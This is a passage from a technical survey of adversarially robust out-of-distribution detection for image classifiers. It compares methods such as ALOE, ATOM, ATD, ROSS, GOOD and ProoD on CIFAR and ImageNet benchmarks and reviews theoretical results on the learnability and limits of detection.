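The table compares ALOE with its parts on CIFAR-10, using MSP as the familiarity score and a limit of 1/255. The attack on the detector altered both familiar and unfamiliar pictures.

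| Training | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, detector attacked | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, classifier attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 10.3% | 94.1% | 25.4% |
| Outlier exposure | 98.5% | 25.1% | 94.6% | 28.9% |
| Adversarial training | 87.2% | 66.7% | 93.0% | 84.8% |
| Adversarial training with unperturbed outliers | 97.8% | 78.4% | 93.4% | 78.6% |
| ALOE | 98.3% | 91.3% | 93.9% | 84.0% |

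ALOE protected the detector with almost no loss of accuracy or ordinary detection performance. Accuracy fell more on CIFAR-100, from 75.3% to 71.6%, and the AUROC under attack was only 61.2%.

The last column bears on whether a better detector makes the classifier harder to fool. ALOE's classifier was much more robust than the ordinary one, but adversarial training alone did slightly better. The perturbed familiar pictures seem to account for the classifier's gain, while the perturbed outliers mainly helped the detector. (On CIFAR-100, ALOE's classifier was 1.4 points more robust than the adversarially trained one.)

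ALOE's detector also misses most ordinary adversarial examples. At a threshold that rejected 5% of normal CIFAR-10 pictures, it rejected 8.9% of pictures altered to fool the classifier. Chen and colleagues consider this correct behaviour, since an altered picture of a horse still shows a horse. CADet instead counts such pictures as anomalies.

### ATOM: choosing useful outliers

Most random outliers are so easy to detect that a detector learns little from them. *ATOM*, by the same five researchers (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020), therefore selects outliers that the current network has trouble recognizing as unfamiliar. The classifier has an extra output for "unfamiliar", whose probability is used as an unfamiliarity score. Before each pass through the training data, the program draws 400,000 outliers at random and sorts them by this score, from most to least familiar-looking. For CIFAR-10,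 it skips the first 50,000 and trains on the next 100,000. The skipped pictures include near-duplicates of CIFAR pictures, and training on those would teach the network to reject familiar objects.

Training perturbs half the outliers in each batch to make them look in-distribution to the detector and leaves the other half unaltered. The table gives the share of out-of-distribution (OOD) images that the detector accepted as in-distribution when its threshold was set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images. For the corruption test, the researchers made 75 corrupted versions of each image and used the one that looked most in-distribution to the detector.

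| Training | Unaltered | Corrupted | Attacked | Corrupted and attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 3.7% | 56.3% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Selected outliers, no perturbations | 1.9% | 30.6% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Perturbed random outliers | 2.7% | 42.3% | 44.3% | 65.2% |
| ATOM | 1.7% | 25.3% | 20.6% | 38.9% |

Selecting outliers did not protect against attacks by itself, but it more than halved the error rate when combined with perturbations. It also helped on corrupted images, which the network had not seen in training. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, ATOM still accepted 38.7% of attacked images and 93.2% of corrupted ones.

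Chen and colleagues support the selection with a simplified model in which familiar data form a bell-shaped cloud in d dimensions. In one version, well-chosen outliers reduce the number of familiar examples needed from roughly d^(3/4) to d^(1/2), ignoring constants and logarithms. With 10,000 dimensions, the number falls from about 1,000 to about 100.

ATOM only perturbs outliers, however, so its training does nothing to stop an attacker from making familiar pictures look strange.

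### Stronger tests of the hardened detectors

Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, retested these defences with PGD attacks on the detector at ε = 8/255. When the attack altered both familiar and unfamiliar pictures in the CIFAR-10 test, every earlier method had an AUROC below 50%. ATOM scored 15.6% when the attack altered only familiar pictures, as its training would suggest. But its score was also low, at 44.7%, when the attack altered only unfamiliar pictures, the case it was designed for.

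They also retested OSAD, a defence that adds two self-supervised tasks to adversarial training, reconstructing the clean picture and predicting transformations. Its developers had attacked only the classifier. Under such attacks its detector kept an AUROC of 81.3%, but altering familiar pictures to fool the detector lowered this to 54.4%. OSAD still did better than plain adversarial training with the same detection score, which reached 46.8%, but it did worse with MSP as the score.

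Azizmalayeri and colleagues' method, ATD (adversarially trained discriminator), starts with an encoder from an adversarially trained classifier. A second network, the discriminator, learns to separate the encoder's representations of familiar pictures from outliers. Some outliers are representations of food pictures, and others are artificial representations made by a generator. The generator is trained to imitate familiar representations, so its output becomes harder to distinguish from them during training. Training perturbs the familiar pictures and the food pictures but not the generator's output, because perturbing that too made the results worse.

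ATD reached 69.3% with both kinds of image under attack. This fell to 2.9% when an ordinary encoder replaced the robust one, and to 51.1% when the robust encoder was kept but the discriminator was trained without perturbations. Much of the detector's robustness therefore comes from an encoder trained to withstand attacks on a classifier, whereas the hope was that a familiarity signal would make the classifier robust.

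### ROSS: the median of noisy copies

ALOE, ATOM and ATD all require training on outliers. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, May 2026) introduced ROSS, which works with an existing classifier and any familiarity score. ROSS makes 25 copies of the input, adds different random noise to each and scores them all. It then takes the median of the 25 scores, m, which is hard for a few extreme values to shift. The median distance of the scores from m, called d, measures how unstable the score is. Stoica and colleagues expect unfamiliar pictures to have less stable scores.

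ROSS rewards stability only if m exceeds a threshold c, set so that 95% of familiar pictures in a validation set pass:

S(x) = min(c, m) + max(0, m − c) · (1 + λ/d)

Take c = 0.60 and λ = 0.05, the value used in the main tests. The scores for three pictures might be:

| Picture | Median m | Instability d | ROSS score | m/d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 0.80 | 0.02 | 1.30 | 40 |
| Apple | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 8 |
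| Blank wall | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.50 | 500 |

The horse and the apple have the same median, but the horse scores higher because its scores agree more closely. The threshold is necessary because simply dividing the median by the instability would make the blank wall look the most familiar, as the last column shows. The wall's scores are low but vary little. In the paper's test on unattacked CIFAR-10 and OOD pictures, this ratio had an AUROC of 39.02%, compared with 84.72% for ROSS and 83.73% for the median alone. All three used GEN, a score based on a generalized entropy of the class probabilities.

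The formula also limits what the stability bonus can do. A picture scores above c exactly when its median is above c, so a guard with its threshold at c accepts the same pictures with or without the bonus. The bonus can only help at stricter thresholds, and the attack experiments don't show how much it adds there because they don't test the median on its own.

### ROSS under attack

The main experiments used 40 steps of PGD. The table gives AUROC on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, averaged over six OOD datasets. The fDBD score estimates how far a representation lies from the classifier's decision boundaries.

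| Score | Familiar pictures attacked | With ROSS | Unfamiliar pictures attacked | With ROSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 27.89% | 52.29% | 3.76% | 52.65% |
| Energy | 20.79% | 56.99% | 3.24% | 51.17% |
| GEN | 26.04% | 56.85% | 3.51% | 54.32% |
| fDBD | 35.54% | 59.10% | 17.86% | 58.81% |

When attacks made unfamiliar pictures pass as familiar, ROSS raised MSP's AUROC by almost 49 points, but only from nearly always wrong to about as good as guessing. The best AUROC in either attack direction was 59.10%. With ROSS on fDBD, a threshold that caught 95% of the unfamiliar pictures would also reject more than 80% of familiar ones. On CIFAR-100, no version reached 45%. ROSS was more useful against weaker attacks. At 2/255, the fDBD version had an AUROC of about 81% in both directions, compared with 76% and 70% for fDBD alone.

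The amount of noise controls how much ordinary detection ROSS gives up. These results are for the GEN version, with the attack on unfamiliar pictures at 8/255:

| Standard deviation of the noise | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.15% | 18.94% |
| 0.05 | 89.55% | 43.85% |
| 0.1 (the main setting) | 84.72% | 54.32% |
| 0.25 | 58.84% | 50.46% |

The attack barely changes the result in the last row because the detector hardly works even when it isn't attacked. Clean performance at the main setting is 6.4 points lower than at the lowest noise level, which seems substantial, although Stoica and colleagues describe the loss at the main setting as minimal.

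ROSS at least adds little running time. A graphics card can process the 25 copies together, so the time per picture rose only from 9.6 to 11.4 milliseconds.

These experiments attacked the underlying score, such as MSP, without accounting for ROSS's noise, median or bonus, and then passed the altered image through ROSS. Stoica and colleagues argue in an appendix that this is the stronger test, because the underlying score gives the attack a clearer gradient. They also attacked the whole of ROSS, averaging gradients over random noise, with five copies and ε = 4/255. This attack was weaker, leaving AUROC about 3 points higher than the standard attack did. Attacks that used no gradients could not reliably lower ROSS's performance at perturbation limits up to 8/255.

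The informed attack did less damage than the uninformed one, which Croce and colleagues describe as a sign of a weak test, so this evidence is weaker than it seems. The appendix gives no result for an informed attack at 8/255 or with 25 copies. The published AUROCs are therefore best read as upper limits.

*Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) tests another defence that uses random steps. On two of three industrial inspection datasets, an informed attack on the full system usually lowered AUROC by 5 to 10 points more than standard PGD did. On the third, it was slightly weaker than PGD.

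### Comparing ROSS with retrained detectors

The ROSS paper and the 2022 retest both used CIFAR-10, PGD and a limit of 8/255, which allows a rough comparison.

| Detector (AUROC) | No attack | Familiar pictures attacked | Unfamiliar pictures attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSS on GEN | 84.7% | 56.9% | 54.3% | not reported |
| ROSS on fDBD | 86.6% | 59.1% | 58.8% | not reported |
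| Adversarial training, MSP | 73.5% | 46.2% | 44.2% | 17.4% |
| ALOE, MSP | 84.3% | 66.4% | 53.8% | 28.7% |
| ATOM | 98.3% | 15.6% | 44.7% | 6.7% |
| ATD | 94.3% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 69.3% |

ROSS comes close to ALOE without retraining, and ATD is far ahead of both, but the tests differ in ways that probably favour ATD. The ROSS tests include CIFAR-100 as OOD data, while the 2022 tests mostly use pictures easier to tell from CIFAR-10, such as digits, scenery and flowers. But ATD faced 100 attack steps aimed at its actual score, while the attack on ROSS was indirect.

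Hardening a detector usually makes it somewhat worse when there is no attack. An undefended vision transformer with the Mahalanobis score reached 99.5% on the 2022 test without an attack, about 5 points more than ATD, but fell to 0.0% when both kinds of picture were attacked. ALOE's 84.3% is also well below the 98.3% it reached when trained for a limit of 1/255. The two ALOE results used different OOD pictures, but the gap suggests that protecting against larger changes weakens ordinary detection more. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, ATD scored 87.7% without an attack and 55.3% when both kinds of picture were attacked, so a larger number of classes remains a problem for retrained detectors too.

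### Changes beyond small pixel values

An attacker can change pixel values by large amounts. In *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022) searched for the rotations, shifts, colour adjustments and newly generated pictures that a detector scored as most familiar. They also tried small pixel changes, up to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.5/255. The search used only the detector's scores, not its gradients. The table gives AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the OOD data.

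| Detector | Unaltered | Small pixel changes | Rotation, shift, scale and shear | Colour | Newly generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 99.7% | 56.6% | 75.1% | 95.3% | 62.0% |
| SSD | 98.9% | 19.9% | 63.1% | 93.6% | 47.9% |
| CSI | 99.8% | 63.0% | 94.0% | 99.2% | 89.3% |
| ATOM | 99.6% | 99.2% | 90.8% | 97.4% | 61.6% |

The four detectors perform almost identically on unaltered pictures. With small pixel changes, SSD fails and CSI gets much worse, so contrastive training on its own does not protect a familiarity score. ATOM is almost unaffected by these changes but does much worse than CSI on generated house numbers. Yoon and colleagues suggest that CSI handles geometric and colour changes well because its training used similar ones. On generated faces, however, CSI did worse than ATOM. Its AUROC fell from 89.0% on real photographs of faces to 48.4% on generated ones,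 while ATOM still scored 77.1%.

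## Proofs and conceptual arguments about the limits of detection

Testing a detector against an attack doesn't show whether a better detector or a stronger attack is possible. Proofs can answer such questions, but only for networks and inputs that meet their assumptions, so their relevance to real pictures depends on whether those assumptions hold there.

### Confidence far from the training data

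*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a very common type of network becomes almost certain of its answers on inputs far enough from its training data. These networks combine ReLU units, which output max(0, t) for an input t, with the usual convolution and pooling layers. Because a ReLU unit is linear on either side of zero, the network divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions. Within each region, every logit is an affine function, meaning a weighted sum of the input numbers plus a constant.

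Now multiply an input x by a growing number α, so that αx moves away from the origin in a straight line. The regions are convex, so a line that has left one can't enter it again. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must end up in one and stay there. From then on, the logit of class k is

fₖ(αx) = α (vₖ · x) + aₖ

where vₖ holds the weights of class k in that region and aₖ is its constant. As α grows, the class with the largest vₖ · x pulls ahead of the others without limit, and softmax turns its lead into a probability that approaches 1.

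Suppose the logits along such a line are 2α − 1 for "horse" and 1.5α + 1 for "frog", so that the "horse" logit minus the "frog" logit is 0.5α − 2.

| α | Lead of "horse" | Probability of "horse" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | 18% |
| 4 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 3 | 95% |
| 20 | 8 | 99.97% |

The network is almost certain at α = 20 simply because the input numbers are large. Dividing all logits by 10, a common way to soften probabilities, only raises the α at which this happens to 164.

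The proof fails if two classes have identical weights in the outermost region, which is hard to imagine in a normally trained network. The restriction to piecewise linear layers matters more, because the problem depends on the architecture. Hein and colleagues also proved that a radial basis function network, whose logits are sums of terms that shrink with distance from the training examples, gives all classes nearly equal probabilities far from those examples. The theorem for piecewise linear networks doesn't directly cover transformers, which contain other kinds of layers.

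Hein and colleagues go too far in concluding that no technique working on the network's outputs can identify inputs that are far from the training data but receive high-confidence predictions. If the two logits are −α and −2α, the first class's probability tends to 1 as α grows, but both logits fall. The negative energy falls with them, so an energy-based detector would reject the input.

The theorem's largest gap is that colour values in an image must lie between 0 and 1, so scaling an image up far enough makes it invalid. Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise by increasing factors until their classifiers reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 8.1 for the CIFAR-10 classifier and 28.1 for the one trained on house numbers, so most of the results were not valid images. But after they forced the values back into the allowed range, both classifiers still gave more than 95% confidence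 to 99.9% of these images. The theorem doesn't imply this experimental result. Training the networks to be unsure about noise, and about noise with small changes chosen to raise confidence most, cut the share of images above 95% confidence to 3.4% for CIFAR-10 but only to 50.2% for house numbers.

The theorem also does not apply to the picture of an apple, which is no further from the origin than a picture of a horse.

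### What familiar data can teach a detector

A detector usually learns from familiar data alone but must reject inputs from sources that nobody specified in advance. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended their 2022 conference paper on when this is possible. They consider a list of situations, each pairing a familiar distribution with an unfamiliar one. They call detection learnable for the list if one training procedure, given enough familiar data, gets as close as desired to the lowest error its type of detector can reach on each pair. The same amount of data must suffice for every pair.

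If α is now the share of unfamiliar inputs in use, the error is

R(α) = (1 − α) R_in + α R_out

where R_in and R_out are the error rates on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The training data reveal nothing about α, so one detector has to be close to the best for every α. This is possible only if

lowest R(α) = (1 − α) · lowest R_in + α · lowest R_out

Overlap between familiar and unfamiliar data violates this condition. Suppose 20% of each falls in a shared region where the two are indistinguishable. A detector that classifies everything else perfectly still has to accept or reject the data in that region.

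| Shared region | Familiar inputs rejected | Unfamiliar inputs accepted | Error if 10% are unfamiliar | Error if 90% are unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0% | 20% | 2% | 18% |
| Reject | 20% | 0% | 18% | 2% |

The right-hand side of the condition is 0 because a detector that accepts everything makes no mistakes on familiar inputs, and one that rejects everything makes none on unfamiliar inputs. The lowest achievable error is 2% in both cases, and reaching it requires knowing which case applies.

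Fang and colleagues prove that no nontrivial type of detector makes detection learnable across all possible pairs of familiar and unfamiliar sources. A similar theorem holds for AUROC, even though AUROC doesn't depend on α. For example, one unfamiliar source may overlap with the pictures of horses and another with the pictures of trucks, and the two require different rankings of the familiar pictures.

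These theorems depend on whether there is overlap, not on how much. If the shared region held 0.1% of the data instead of 20%, detection would still count as unlearnable, even though the wrong choice would add less than 0.1 percentage points to the error. The theorems prove that no method always approaches the best result, which is much weaker than proving that every method performs badly.

Removing the overlap is not enough either. If the list contains every pair without overlap, fully connected networks can learn detection only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet that condition, but there are about 10^7398 possible pictures of CIFAR-10's size. Fang and colleagues show that, with a single familiar class, the network must be able to represent almost every way of dividing the possible inputs into accepted and rejected ones.

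The theoretical results are more positive for far-OOD inputs. If inputs are bounded and the far-OOD ones lie more than some distance τ from the in-distribution data, nearest-neighbour detection approaches the best result as the amount of data grows. Fang and colleagues left near-OOD detection as an open question.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, made progress by relaxing the definition of learnability. In their non-uniform version, the amount of data needed may differ between pairs of familiar and unfamiliar distributions, and the procedure keeps drawing examples until it has enough. For far-OOD detection, where every unfamiliar input lies more than τ from the familiar data, they accept anything within τ of a training example. This never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer and fewer familiar ones as examples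 accumulate. A similar procedure works without this gap if the density of the familiar or the unfamiliar data changes gradually enough to be Hölder continuous, so some near-OOD detection is learnable too.

They also show how detection can fail without such an assumption. Suppose 99% of the familiar data lie on a circle and 1% inside it. Given that the familiar region is convex, a procedure can safely accept everything inside the polygon that joins its outermost examples. But the polygon meets the circle only at its corners, so the procedure accepts at most 1% of the familiar data, however many examples it uses.

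Garov and Chaudhuri disproved the conjecture that detection is learnable whenever a perfect detector exists within a class simple enough for ordinary supervised learning. Their counterexample uses detectors that each accept every number from 0 to 1 except one. A learner cannot tell from a finite sample of familiar numbers which one to reject.

These results give little indication of how many pictures a real detector needs. Splitting each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 picture into a low half and a high half gives about 10^925 combinations, and a procedure that needed examples near all of them would be impossible to carry out. Nearest-neighbour detectors presumably work because real pictures occupy a tiny part of this space, an assumption the theorems don't make.

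### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) studies altered images of known classes instead. It shows how to turn a robust detector into a robust classifier, which is the most direct link between the two uses of detection.

Let D be a classifier with a detector, so that it either labels a picture or rejects it. D is robust up to distance ε on a picture x of class y if it labels x correctly and either labels as y or rejects every picture within ε of x. Tramèr builds a classifier C from D. Given a possibly altered picture x̂, C outputs D's label if D accepts x̂. Otherwise, C searches for any picture x′ within ε/2 of x̂ that D accepts, and outputs D's label for x′. If there is none, C guesses.

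If D is robust up to ε on x, then C labels every x̂ within ε/2 of x correctly:

1. If D accepts x̂, its label must be y, because x̂ lies within ε of x.
2. If D rejects x̂, an acceptable picture exists within ε/2, because x itself is one.
3. C may find a different picture x′. By the triangle inequality, d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.
4. Within ε of x, D gives only the label y or a rejection. It accepted x′, so its label for x′ is y.

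If D has a robust accuracy of 75% at 8/255, C therefore has a robust accuracy of at least 75% at 4/255. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

C is usually impossible to run. D is a deep network, so the set of pictures it accepts has no simple shape, and a search that follows gradients can get stuck before it finds one that D accepts. Checking every picture is infeasible, because under a limit of 4/255 each colour value can take nine levels, which gives about 10^2931 pictures at CIFAR-10's size. The repair method that Croce and colleagues re-evaluated, which uses a detector's output, resembles C, but it made the classifier less robust. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which requires a robust detector and a search that succeeds.

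Tramèr also proves the converse. A classifier that is robust up to ε/2 can be turned into a detector that rejects x̂ if any picture within ε/2 of it gets a different label. If this detector accepted an x̂ within ε of x but labeled it "frog" instead of "horse", the picture halfway between them would lie within ε/2 of both. That picture would have to be labeled "frog", because the detector accepted x̂, and "horse", because the classifier is robust on x, which is a contradiction. The theorem is stated for any measure of distance, but this step needs a halfway point, which exists for the usual measures of pixel changes but not for every possible measure. The detector also rejects every unaltered picture on which the classifier isn't robust, so its ordinary accuracy can be low.

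In practice, the reduction is mainly useful for checking whether claims about detectors are plausible. Tramèr converted the published results of 14 detectors into robust accuracies and compared each with the best classifier then available at half the distance. Twelve implied a classifier far better than any known. The Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues, for example, implied at least 81% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 10/255, where the best classifier reached 59%. Another detector implied 75% at a distance where the best classifier reached 30%. Weak testing probably explains these results, since most of the detectors were tested only against fixed attacks, and stronger attacks later broke many of them. The check requires a false alarm rate and a miss rate at the same threshold, so a single AUROC like CADet's is not enough.

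Tramèr argues that the implied classifier C can be compared with real ones despite being slow, because robust classifiers seem to be limited more by a shortage of data than of computation. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, so the difficulty lies in generalizing to new ones. C needs no more training data than D. This evidence is not conclusive, since someone may yet find a way to use extra computation to make classifiers more robust.

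The reduction therefore does not rule out good detectors. Tramèr infers that the option to reject helps robustness little, if at all, but the factor of two in distance could be valuable. The best CIFAR-10 classifier in the comparison scored 79% at 4/255 and 59% at 10/255. A detector that scored 79% at 8/255 would pass the check and still be an improvement. Results for certified methods, whose robustness is mathematically guaranteed, closely match the predicted factor of two. The best certified classifier in the paper scored 39% at 4/255, and the best certified detector scored 37% at 8/255.

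### Whether detectors measure the right thing

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object to the whole approach of detecting unfamiliar inputs with a classifier trained only on familiar classes. Feature-based scores measure whether an input's representation is unusual, and uncertainty-based scores measure doubt about which known class to choose, but neither measures whether the input comes from a different source. For example, a classifier for cats and dogs may confidently label an airplane a cat if the airplane happens to have the features that separate cats from dogs.

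Their simplest experiment tests feature-based scores. They trained a network to classify CIFAR-10's airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The network didn't need the features that distinguish cats from dogs to tell cats from airplanes and trucks, and its representations of cats and dogs overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%. The encoder created this overlap, which doesn't exist in the pictures themselves. The impossibility theorems of Fang and colleagues could therefore apply to any detector that uses only the representations, even if they don't apply to the pictures.

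Even when the representation contains useful features, a detector may fail to pick them out. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues used example OOD images to select the most informative directions for the Mahalanobis score. This raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but directions chosen for one OOD collection made detection worse on others. They also trained a linear classifier on both familiar and OOD representations, and treated its remaining error as a limit for any feature-based detector. With the largest DINOv2 encoder, this error was still more than 5% on a difficult set of new classes. It isn't necessarily a limit for all such detectors, though, because a non-linear one might separate representations that a linear one can't.

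Li and colleagues show that uncertainty can be high for familiar pictures and low for unfamiliar ones. Some ImageNet pictures contain objects from several ImageNet classes, so a classifier should be unsure of the label even though the pictures are familiar. Uncertainty scores separated these pictures from pictures of new classes with an AUROC of only about 60%. Classifiers were also as confident about pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, as about familiar pictures.

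Li and colleagues argue that estimating epistemic uncertainty doesn't solve the problem either. This uncertainty about a model's weights disappears with unlimited familiar data, but unfamiliar inputs still exist. In their experiment with a linear layer on fixed features, detection got worse as the training set grew. The argument assumes that familiar data eventually determine all the weights. In a large network, some weights may affect only the predictions for unfamiliar inputs, and uncertainty about those weights could remain.

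They make a related argument against using a model of the familiar data's density. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers from a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar ones come from the same curve centred on 2. A score based on the true familiar density gives −2 and 2 the same value. A badly wrong model, with its centre moved towards minus infinity, ranks lower numbers as more familiar and does better here, with an AUROC of 92.1% against 85.5% for the true density. But if the unfamiliar numbers were centred on −2, the wrong model's AUROC would fall to 7.9%, while the true density's would stay at 85.5%. The true density is therefore a sensible choice for a developer who doesn't know which unfamiliar inputs to expect, even though it is not the best for any particular source.

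A developer could reply that a guard doesn't need to identify where an input came from, as long as it can predict whether the classifier's answer will be wrong. This reply answers some of the paper's examples. Rejecting an ambiguous familiar picture is reasonable if the classifier is likely to get it wrong. One of the paper's language tests treats SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, as OOD for a classifier trained on a similar collection called Multi-NLI. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar pairs, the detectors also accepted more than 95% of the SNLI pairs. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so the classifier may well get many of those pairs right, and a guard that rejected them all would discard those correct answers.

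A classifier trained only on airplanes, cats and trucks mislabels every dog, and a detector that can't distinguish dogs from cats will miss most of those errors. Predicting the errors therefore still requires features that the classifier didn't need for its training task.

Self-supervised training can supply such features, and results for large frozen encoders suggest that it works to a considerable extent. Other remedies have drawbacks. Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on images of known classes in an altered style or condition, which a robust classifier should get right. Adding an explicit "unseen" class helped only when the unfamiliar training examples resembled those seen at test time. For example, a network trained to separate keyboards and porcupines from cups and skyscrapers recognized bottles and cans as unfamiliar,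 but not hamsters and mice.

### Detectors with a guarantee

Certified detectors replace the search for attacks with a proof about each picture. This is useful because a detector can withstand one set of attacks and may still fail under another. In a test by Yoon and colleagues, pixel changes of up to 0.01 hardly affected ATOM. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein retrained ATOM for *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (2021) and attacked it with several methods and starting points. With the same limit on pixel changes, its AUROC on house numbers fell to 24.1%.

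*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) introduces GOOD, the first of two related certified detectors. GOOD uses interval bound propagation, which carries a lowest and a highest possible value through the network instead of a single number. Suppose a unit multiplies two colour values by 2 and −1 and adds the results. If the values are 0.50 and 0.30 and can each change by up to 0.01 in either direction, the highest possible output is 2 × 0.51 − 0.29 = 0.73 and the lowest is 2 × 0.49 − 0.31 = 0.67. Each layer passes its intervals to the next, up to the logits.

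The last step gives an upper limit uₖₗ on how far the logit of class k can exceed that of class l. For any altered picture within the limit, the confidence is then at most

maxₖ 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−uₖₗ)), where the sum runs over all classes l other than k

With ten classes, the confidence is always at least 10%, and if no logit can exceed another by more than 1, no attack can raise it above about 23%. For a picture of a chimpanzee, Bitterwolf and colleagues report a guaranteed upper limit of 22.7% after any change of up to 0.01.

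The intervals are always valid but often too wide, because the method ignores how the units' values depend on each other. If the next layer subtracts the unit in the example from an identical copy, the true result is always 0, but the computed interval runs from −0.06 to 0.06. This excess width builds up from layer to layer. GOOD therefore trains the network to keep the final limits low on a large collection of outliers, and it works only with fairly shallow networks.

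The table shows results with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, where an attack can change the OOD pictures by up to 0.01. The guaranteed AUROC is calculated from the highest confidence that the proof allows for each OOD picture, so no attack within this limit can push the AUROC below the guaranteed value.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, attacked | Guaranteed AUROC |
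|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.1% | 84.3% | 13.0% | 0% |
| Outlier exposure | 90.7% | 92.4% | 11.0% | 0% |
| GOOD, limits enforced on 80% of outliers | 90.1% | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |
| GOOD, limits enforced on all outliers | 90.1% | 70.0% | 54.7% | 54.2% |

GOOD barely affected accuracy, but the strongest guarantee lowered ordinary detection by more than 14 points compared with normal training. Some of the outliers show CIFAR-10 classes, so forcing the network to give low confidence on all outliers also lowers its confidence on familiar pictures. The accuracy of about 90% is also low for CIFAR-10, because the network is shallow.

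ProoD, the method of Meinke and colleagues, avoids most of these costs by moving the proof to a small second network. This network outputs q(x), the probability that the input is familiar, and the system mixes the classifier's probabilities with equal ones:

p(y | x) = q(x) · p_classifier(y | x) + (1 − q(x)) / K

where K is the number of classes. A classifier's probability can't exceed 1, so the confidence is at most 1/K + q_max · (K − 1)/K, where q_max is the highest value that q can take within the attack limit. If interval bounds show that q stays below 0.2 around a picture of an apple, a ten-class system can't be more than 28% confident about it, even if the attacker makes the classifier completely sure. The classifier can be any network, because the proof doesn't involve it.

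ProoD also removes the overconfidence that Hein and colleagues had found. The second network's last layer has only negative weights, and its inputs are never negative because they come from ReLU units. Far from the data, at least one of these inputs usually grows without limit, so the network's output falls without limit. As a result, q tends to 0 and every class's probability tends to 1/K.

For a test on larger pictures, Meinke and colleagues used nine groups of animals from ImageNet as the familiar data. With flowers as the OOD data and changes of up to 0.01, the results were:

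| System | Accuracy | AUROC, no attack | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3% | 92.3% | 0% |
| Outlier exposure | 97.1% | 96.9% | 0% |
| Second network alone | not a classifier | 81.5% | 76.8% |
| ProoD | 97.3% | 96.9% | 57.5% |

ProoD matched outlier exposure in ordinary use and added a guarantee. In the CIFAR experiments, its second network was 11 MB, less than a third of the classifier's size. ProoD's guarantee is weaker than the one the second network gives by itself. The second network's raw values of q are low even for familiar pictures, so Meinke and colleagues shifted them upwards, which also raises the limits for unfamiliar pictures.

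A guaranteed AUROC of 57.5% is modest, since a detector that ignored its input and output a random number would score 50% under any attack, though it would do no better without one. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, ProoD's guaranteed AUROC was only 17.3% for CIFAR-10 pictures and 19.7% for house numbers. When the threshold was set to keep 95% of familiar pictures, none of the methods that Meinke and colleagues examined, including ProoD, could guarantee a useful limit on how many attacked OOD pictures are accepted.

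GOOD and ProoD need suitable outliers for training, and their proofs cover only small changes to unfamiliar pictures. They don't cover a picture of a horse altered so that the classifier labels it a frog. Protecting against such changes requires a classifier separately trained to resist them. Meinke and colleagues combined ProoD with one and found that detection of unfamiliar pictures improved both with and without an attack, but the combined system has the lower accuracy that comes with robust training.
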